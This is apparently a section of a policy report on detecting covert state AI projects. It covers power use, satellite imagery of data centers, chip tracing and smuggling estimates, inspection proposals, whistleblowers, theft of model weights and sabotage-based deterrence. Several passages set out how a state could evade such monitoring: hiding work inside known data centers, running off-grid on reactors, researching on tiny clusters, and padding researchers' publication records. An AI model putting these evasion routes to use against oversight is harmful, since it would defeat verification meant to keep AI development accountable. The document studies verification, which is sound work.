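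The cluster would also stand out in power records. It would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and its demand would barely fall at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and some of the mines draw up to 500 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the size of a load cannot identify a site as an AI facility. A rival would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, and a state with a secret project would be unlikely to allow that.

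More efficient chips reduce this footprint. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses a separate power figure for each Nvidia chip when it converts OpenAI's megawatts into computing capacity. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, the same computing power would need about 66 megawatts after two years, 34 after four, and less than 10 after almost eight.

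A project keeping up with the leading companies would still need more electrical power each year, even with the assumed gains in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record more than triples each year, and the electrical power needed to match it would more than double. Efficiency mainly helps a project that can achieve its aims with a fixed amount of computing power.

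### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for in photographs with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. A large AI data center usually has a wide, flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and either chillers or cooling towers with big round fans. The developer Khazna announced a footprint of 100,000 square meters for its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, about ten times the area of the main hall at Tarmiya.

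Analysts can estimate a site's power use by counting its cooling units. For xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. The substations allowed a more precise estimate. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts, and photographs showed another of about the same size. An analyst could infer that the second would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's later announcement.

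Dated photographs can also expose false claims. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month shows that builders had not finished the foundations. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at xAI's second Memphis site. These companies had reasons to make their projects look bigger, while the builders of a secret project would want it to look smaller, but analysts could use the same methods on either once they knew where to look.

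Finding an unknown site is harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to this, because even very large data centers can look like generic industrial buildings. But Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

That threshold comes from Joshua Clymer's test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample. The four it missed had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

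Cooling explains much of the difference. Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. Smaller clusters use more ordinary equipment:

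| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from above | Known data centers of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts in the last column are rough worldwide estimates, and probably too low because they miss many company-owned and Chinese sites.

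Clymer's test does not settle the disagreement, because recognizing a data center in a photograph is easier than searching a whole country for one. If a program spotted every large data center but also wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, analysts searching a country with 500,000 large buildings would have to investigate about 500 false alarms. Ten megawatts is therefore better understood as the size above which a data center looks unusual, though analysts may still miss it.

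Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold is based on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If a state tried to hide one, they could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

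Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power, computing capacity and cost of the world's largest AI data centers, using satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. One of its most detailed entries outside the United States covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025.

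Epoch AI's analysts look mainly at a building's cooling towers to judge whether it is running. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a tower's fan leaves colored streaks in the picture when it is spinning. In March 2026 the campus's fourth building had its cooling towers, but analysts saw no water vapor above them and a crane still stood over the roof. They concluded the building was not yet operating at full capacity. By 12 May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so they counted it as operational.

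By August, three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI puts the cost at $6.4 billion. These estimates rely on satellite images, company disclosures and the assumption that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, a reported figure for the whole district. If Huawei's own buildings were much fuller or emptier than that, the estimates would be off even with clear photographs.

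The campus uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly 60 percent more than an H100 itself. By the same projections, a building due to open in early 2028 will add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A Chinese project that relied on Huawei's chips would therefore be considerably easier to see than one with the same computing power that used Nvidia's.

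A November 2026 study summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that Horinger had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. This implies that Colossus 2 had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The Horinger case is good evidence that outsiders can use public information to measure a known data center and identify the month when a building starts up. It is much weaker evidence that they could find a secret one, since Huawei and the local government had announced the project.

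### Counting the chips

A rival can start with the chip factories instead of looking for the project's buildings. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few suppliers, governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data center, or stop production.

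Huawei's production is a small, partial exception. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main constraint. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its 2028 domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

American analysts relied on a similar argument about uranium in the 1940s, and it led them to expect the first Soviet bomb later than it came. The argument is stronger for chips because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, factories for the most advanced ones are currently too large and complex to build in secret. But it still depends on knowing about every source of supply.

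Epoch AI has the best public accounts of existing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the 4.5 million untraced chips, about 1.1 million were counted in the Chinese total and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Tracing is easier because ownership is highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American technology companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

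Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster, which cannot contain more chips than are missing from the accounts. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would limit a hidden cluster to about that number.

This limit is rough because the reduction from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment. The argument also assumes that a known owner would not keep chips at a secret site. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the world's total. It knew who owned most of the rest but had not confirmed where they were. A government running a secret project could ask a company for some of those chips.

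If the million chips were all H100s, they would have almost as much computing power as Colossus 2 and draw about 1,300 megawatts, 130 times the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Satellite photographs therefore limit the size of a single hidden site much more tightly than chip accounts do. Chip accounts are more useful for estimating the total computing power a state could have outside the known sites.

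### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

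Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first was to add up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

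The analysts then had to guess what share of the smuggling had been detected. Their median assumption was about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 percent in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another. After discounting doubtful cases, the analysts used this method to estimate that about 530,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled.

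The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the estimated number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a vendor. This gave about 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

The two results are close, but both depend heavily on assumptions about unseen activity. Earlier estimates by the newsletter ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are in the same range, but they provide little independent support. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures, and Epoch AI modeled its market estimate on the think tank's method.

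Trade statistics are a better check because they come from customs records instead of reports about smugglers. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the difference of about $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. This supports the claim that smuggling was large, but accounts for only about a quarter of the central estimate.

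The estimated 660,000 chips probably went to many different buyers in China rather than to one secret cluster, since reporters found dozens of vendors, many with small orders. But the estimate shows how far chip accounting can fall short even with few manufacturers and strong American interest in where their products go. Its low and high ends differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the biggest known data center holds.

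### How much a covert project could divert

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. It estimates that if China began preparing to cheat a year in advance, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is an 80 percent confidence interval and assumes that both governments act competently.

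In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median estimate was about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of detection. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the figure is about 500,000.

Even the top of this range, a million chips, would be about 5 percent of today's total, a much smaller share than Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. The estimates describe different situations, since Koopmanschap and Barten start from what public sources can trace now, while the AI Futures Project assumes the United States is carrying out the monitoring policies in the project's plan.

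"Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard. The United States had ambiguous evidence about Dimona from 1958 and about Tarmiya before the Gulf War. Some projects within the estimated range might therefore arouse strong suspicion, and a government would have to decide whether to act on it.

The group acknowledges that its figures are uncertain. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and it lists the subject among those where further research could significantly improve the analysis.

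Readers challenged the estimate and its implications in an online discussion with the AI Futures Project. One asked why the covert project in the story would need more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one, especially when the plan makes new research public. The group replied that computing power drives progress, and that 500,000 H100-equivalents would be a tiny fraction of the world's total. It also wants most progress during the agreement to come from additional chips, because a covert project can copy published ideas but not hardware. This answer would no longer hold if a breakthrough made much smaller clusters sufficient.

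Another critic was less worried about covert projects and put the chance that spies would discover one at over 70 percent. The critic gave no data for this figure, and the historical record has none. Soviet spies found the Manhattan Project very early, but Western services apparently had no source inside Biopreparat until Pasechnik defected in 1989. The same critic argued more persuasively that AI chips probably wear out after about five years. If so, a hidden cluster would lose computing power unless the state could keep replacing its chips, and replacing them would create new chances of detection.

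That critic wanted governments to dismantle the chip supply chain, arguing that factories and machines are easier to control than research. The AI Futures Project said this might be as good as its own plan or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips could have a large advantage if everyone else had given theirs up. The same project would have little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of chips. Another reader cited a Reuters report that engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in 2025 and that the Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028. Success would weaken any plan that relies on ASML's monopoly on these machines.

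The group also says that by 2040 it would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to lie detectors and better ways of checking AI systems without revealing private data. These tools may not work as well as the scenario assumes. Without them, the group is less sure, but still thinks it very likely that someone would detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

### Proposed inspections

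Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI. Seven include inspectors at data centers, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six would use satellites, and six would allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site.

A strict version would work roughly as follows:

1. Each state declares its AI chips and moves them into monitored data centers.
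2. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the sites, while instruments measure power use and network traffic.
3. Inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check that it produces the results the operator reported.
4. Other inspectors track new chips from the factory to a monitored site.
5. If inspectors cannot verify what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

The first three steps resemble nuclear safeguards. If inspectors could visit only declared sites, these steps would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited before 1991. Challenge inspections are meant to close that gap, much as the IAEA's 1997 protocol did for nuclear sites.

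Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring declared data centers and tracking new chips are technically feasible. They consider finding hidden chips the weakest part of any agreement, and expect it to become harder as better algorithms and hardware allow smaller clusters to do dangerous work. Tracking new chips would make the search more manageable, because inspectors would then only have to find chips made before the agreement.

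The analysis leaves out the politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after an inspector found a violation. Politics decided much of what happened at Dimona, where Israel refused to let visitors take samples and Washington did not insist.

Some proposed rules would also cover computing clusters far too small for satellites to check. A 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which draw about 20 kilowatts. That is about 600 times smaller than the clusters satellites reliably recognize, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on chip records, inspectors and people willing to report what they knew.

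## What outside evidence of an AI project would miss

Satellite photographs and chip records can show that a state has a large data center, but not what its chips are used for. Some parts of an AI project are barely visible from outside. A small team can test new methods on a few chips, and a spy can copy a finished model without building anything.

### Secret work in known data centers

A state can hide an AI project in a publicly known data center, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work in Biopreparat's institutes. A company that runs chatbots for the public could set aside some of its chips for the government without changing how its buildings, cooling towers and power lines look.

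Even a small share of a big site would give a secret project a lot of computing power. Five percent of Colossus 2 is about 60,000 H100-equivalents, six times the size at which a separate data center is reliably recognizable in satellite images. Rivals would see no new building, and little change in heat because the chips would have been running anyway.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems often work identically, so checking what a system is for would mean looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. That might work for systems a state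 admits to having, but a state would not mark a secret project.

Inspectors could learn more if the owner of the chips cooperated. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes software that uses power draw and memory use to judge whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Cloud companies already look for unauthorized cryptocurrency mining in a similar way. But Scher thinks most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be too subtle for this software to enforce.

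Power records can also miss a project that generates its own electricity off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts of electricity. A state could run 100,000 H100s by putting a few such reactors at a secret site.

### Research on a handful of chips

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The 2026 paper is about how governments could check that nobody was secretly improving AI methods during such a halt. Scher thinks covert AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

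The main evidence is a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. About half also took less than roughly 10^21 operations in total, which eight H100s could finish in about four days at 40 percent of their top speed. Eight H100s draw about a thousandth as much power as the smallest data centers that can be reliably recognized in satellite images. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters of this size.

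A team with one server might still be unable to keep up with the leading companies. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefits of several of the most important methods vary with scale. The team might produce a list of promising ideas without knowing which would improve a leading model. To find out, it would need a much larger cluster, which is easier to detect.

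Scher expects a cheating state to do its early research on a small secret cluster, then try to use large known data centers for the final training. Inspectors could therefore review the training code at those sites for undisclosed methods. This is one of the paper's more promising ideas because it would force a cheater to reveal its methods or build a large secret cluster. But it requires access to the code, so it would not help a rival watching from outside.

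### What insiders could reveal

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce restrictions on research, eight of them aimed at covert projects, and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find such projects. Governments could pay for tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's whole family.

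Inspectors could interview researchers and search for notes, since most researchers keep records of their experiments. The treaty banning chemical weapons gives inspectors the right to interview staff. It also lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but no member has ever done so. Scher also suggests lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they work for screening.

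Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat when photographs could not, which supports Scher's preference for human sources. But Pasechnik defected about eighteen years after Moscow decided to expand its program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that spies, leaks and interviews can add confidence that no secret project exists. They can do so only if the sources would probably have heard of one. Western services apparently had no source inside Biopreparat before Pasechnik, so they could infer very little from the lack of reports.

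A secret AI team could also be much smaller than Biopreparat. Counting only people who knew its purpose, the Manhattan Project had roughly one known Soviet spy for every 750 person-years. At that rate, a team of 50 working for three years would have 0.2 spies on average, so it would most likely have none. The rate may be even lower for a modern project, because the Soviet Union could draw on communist sympathizers all over the world and no government has an equivalent today. But some AI researchers believe software should be open to everyone, which resembles Fuchs's reason for spying. Others might pass on secrets out of nationalism, for money, or because the project frightened them.

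Automation could further reduce the number of potential informants. AI companies are working to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do much or all of it by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need computing power but few human experts. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could monitor people, and with fewer legal and moral objections, but only on chips they knew about.

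### Stealing a model instead of a design

Soviet spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material on the atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spying, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Even with this material, it had to mine uranium and build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. A spy who stole the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that determine how it responds, would have the finished product. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

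A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would be a one-terabyte file. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. One copy would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. A state that copied the file would need many more chips to use the model widely, but it could skip the original training, which takes the largest clusters. It could therefore obtain a leading model without building the kind of site that satellites find most easily.

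The size of the file does give a company's security staff a chance to notice. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the same theft would take about three months.

A stolen model would also go out of date, and the thief would need other knowledge to build a better one. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission advising Congress on China that stolen blueprints had helped the country, but that it would gain more from knowing how to turn them into working systems. A thief with the designs for one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, for example, would still lack the decades of experience needed to keep it running. Lohn expects this protection to weaken as companies digitize more of their working knowledge for AI agents to use, because hackers can then steal it.

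If AI progress comes mainly from adding computing power, no single idea may be as valuable to a spy as the implosion design was. That is a good reason to worry less about stolen ideas, but not about stolen weights. The weights are the product of that computing power, so the more a model costs to train, the more a thief saves by copying it.

According to Lohn, China has mixed incentives to steal American models. Its government blocks American AI services, and its companies mostly compete by offering free models that are good enough for many uses. But when Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model for others to test, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic also accuse China of distillation, which means training a copy on another model's answers. This requires only access to the model, not a spy inside the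 company.

Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind the leading American ones. Stealing the best released model would therefore save China about six months, which is less than the Soviet Union may have gained from its atomic spies. Stealing an unreleased model could save more time. Six months would matter more if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that theft defeats the purpose of an American race to superintelligence. Rivals will keep pace if their spies can steal the work, and may attack the project before it succeeds if they can't. The argument gives too little weight to partial theft. Spies might steal enough to alarm their government but not enough for it to catch up, so the United States would face both theft and a higher risk of attack.

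### Whether anyone would notice a silence

The Manhattan Project had no commercial competitors trying to hire its physicists. AI researchers often move between companies and take their know-how with them. Lohn also describes Chinese programs that recruit foreign experts. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that trying to restrict such knowledge will probably fail, because the main methods have been spreading around the world since 2017.

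A method is probably hard to keep secret for long, but a project could stay secret longer. A researcher who changes jobs may know a useful technique without knowing what the old employer plans to do with it. A government could also stop members of a secret team from leaving or publishing.

That would leave a gap in publications like the one Flerov noticed in 1942, but it would be harder to recognize today. Flerov worked in a small field where scientists had published openly, and he was looking for responses to his own discovery. Leading AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, and Scher suggests that public knowledge may be several months behind theirs. If one of these companies published less, it might just be protecting its profits.

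The disappearance of researchers from public view might be a better clue than missing papers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to the most advanced AI. An intelligence service could follow their papers, conference talks and job changes, and look for a group of specialists who disappeared from public view at about the same time. The IAEA already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. But a state that expected this could have its researchers keep publishing minor papers. Even if a rival correctly interpreted the disappearances, it would learn only that the project probably existed.

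### A pledge not to run a secret project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which later heard Lohn's testimony, recommended that Congress set up a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Because the recommendation was public, rivals would know about this program from the start, unlike the Manhattan Project. The government could still keep the program's methods and progress secret.

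Chessen and Martell prefer a program modeled on Apollo, the public, civilian-led effort to land on the moon. They say the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of the American economy a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. In their view, a secret military program would increase public distrust of AI and could start a race with China, which can build power plants and other infrastructure very quickly.

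A government could also promise not to run any secret AGI project, which would leave it free to build AGI openly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical, because without them countries may be unable to trust that their rivals have no hidden projects. It suggests starting to track all AI chips now, before anyone has built a secret data center.

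A pledge could also help insiders, because an engineer who found a secret project would know that it broke an official promise. Scher suggests that leaders should publicly declare work on such a project a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. The director of the CIA set a precedent for this kind of instruction in 1973, when he ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter.

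The pledge could be useful even if it left some doubt. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that rivals are uncertain whether AI will give anyone that much power and whether the United States would abuse it. A promise that makes rivals somewhat less afraid might therefore be enough to prevent an attack, and it might need to hold only until those rivals catch up.

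Belonging to a treaty has helped governments hide that they were violating it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention intending to break it, and Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to avoid attracting attention. A government planning a secret AI project would have the same reason to sign a pledge.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises about powerful AI are especially hard to believe. A government could gain much more by breaking its word than it would lose in reputation. Its leaders can also change, or the same leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

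Secrecy makes the first problem worse, because a government faces a penalty for breaking a promise only if someone finds out. Suppose a state would keep the gains from a secret project even if it were caught. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter the project. At 50 percent, it has to be only more than twice the gain. Chip tracking and inspections raise the chance of discovery, so a pledge is much more effective with them than alone.

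Even an openly announced AGI program could provide cover for a secret one, as the Soreq reactor did for Dimona. Rivals might assume that any unexplained chips or researchers belonged to the public program.

The aim of American talks with China about AI is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would limit Chinese AI development somewhat and American development modestly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that his approach treats a dialogue about reducing risks as an arms control negotiation.

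### Whether rivals would see the project in time

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that major powers will sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then bomb data centers if those failed. The threat can deter a project only if rivals are likely to discover the project before it succeeds.

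Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of this assumption in a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A leading AI project needs billions of dollars of hardware, and they argue that its data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a spy could get into most of these companies through one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the office messaging program.

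Rivals might also have a reasonable amount of time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the most dangerous step to be AI systems designing their own successors without human help, and say most projections have this process taking months to years to produce superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that China would probably notice an American project nearing success from its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities. The Manhattan Project supports this view, since the Soviets received their first reports of it before the US Army took over.

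Jason Ross Arnold makes the most detailed case that outside observers could misjudge an AI project in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Rivals can count chips and data centers, but better methods can produce rapid progress without more of either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold also doubts that spies could follow a dozen or more companies at once, or react in time to a sudden breakthrough. A false alarm could be just as dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

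There may also be no clear event to watch for. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which released radioactive particles that aircraft collected. Nothing similar is likely to show that someone has built superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposed limits on AI development unclear and impossible to monitor. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

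Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their plan. They are right, but their plan depends on visibility more than most. Mazarr proposes that each government both promise not to attack the other's AI projects and prepare its own society to withstand AI-related harm. Those preparations would still be useful if intelligence about a rival were wrong, but a sabotage campaign based on the same error could start a war.

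The assumption is much stronger for a project's existence than for its progress. Rivals would probably see a new data center with a million chips, and they already watch the leading companies. The closest historical comparison is therefore the first Soviet bomb. American analysts knew it was under development, but the date they thought most likely was nearly four years too late. A similar error would be longer than most of the warning time Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

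Rivals may not stop a project even if they detect it in time. The United States recognized the purpose of Dimona years before Israel had a weapon, but did not stop the project. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret plants. The threat of sabotage could also encourage states to hide or disperse their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hiding or dispersing a project would slow it down, and that trying to protect it from attack would signal hostile intentions to rivals. Their first point is sound, but the second holds only if rivals notice the protection. A state might also protect its data centers only because it feared an attack.

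Some hope that deterrence will eventually persuade states to accept inspections and location checks on chips. These would greatly improve visibility, but a rival could also use a full register of chips to work out where to strike. Israeli officials raised a similar objection to international inspectors at Dimona.
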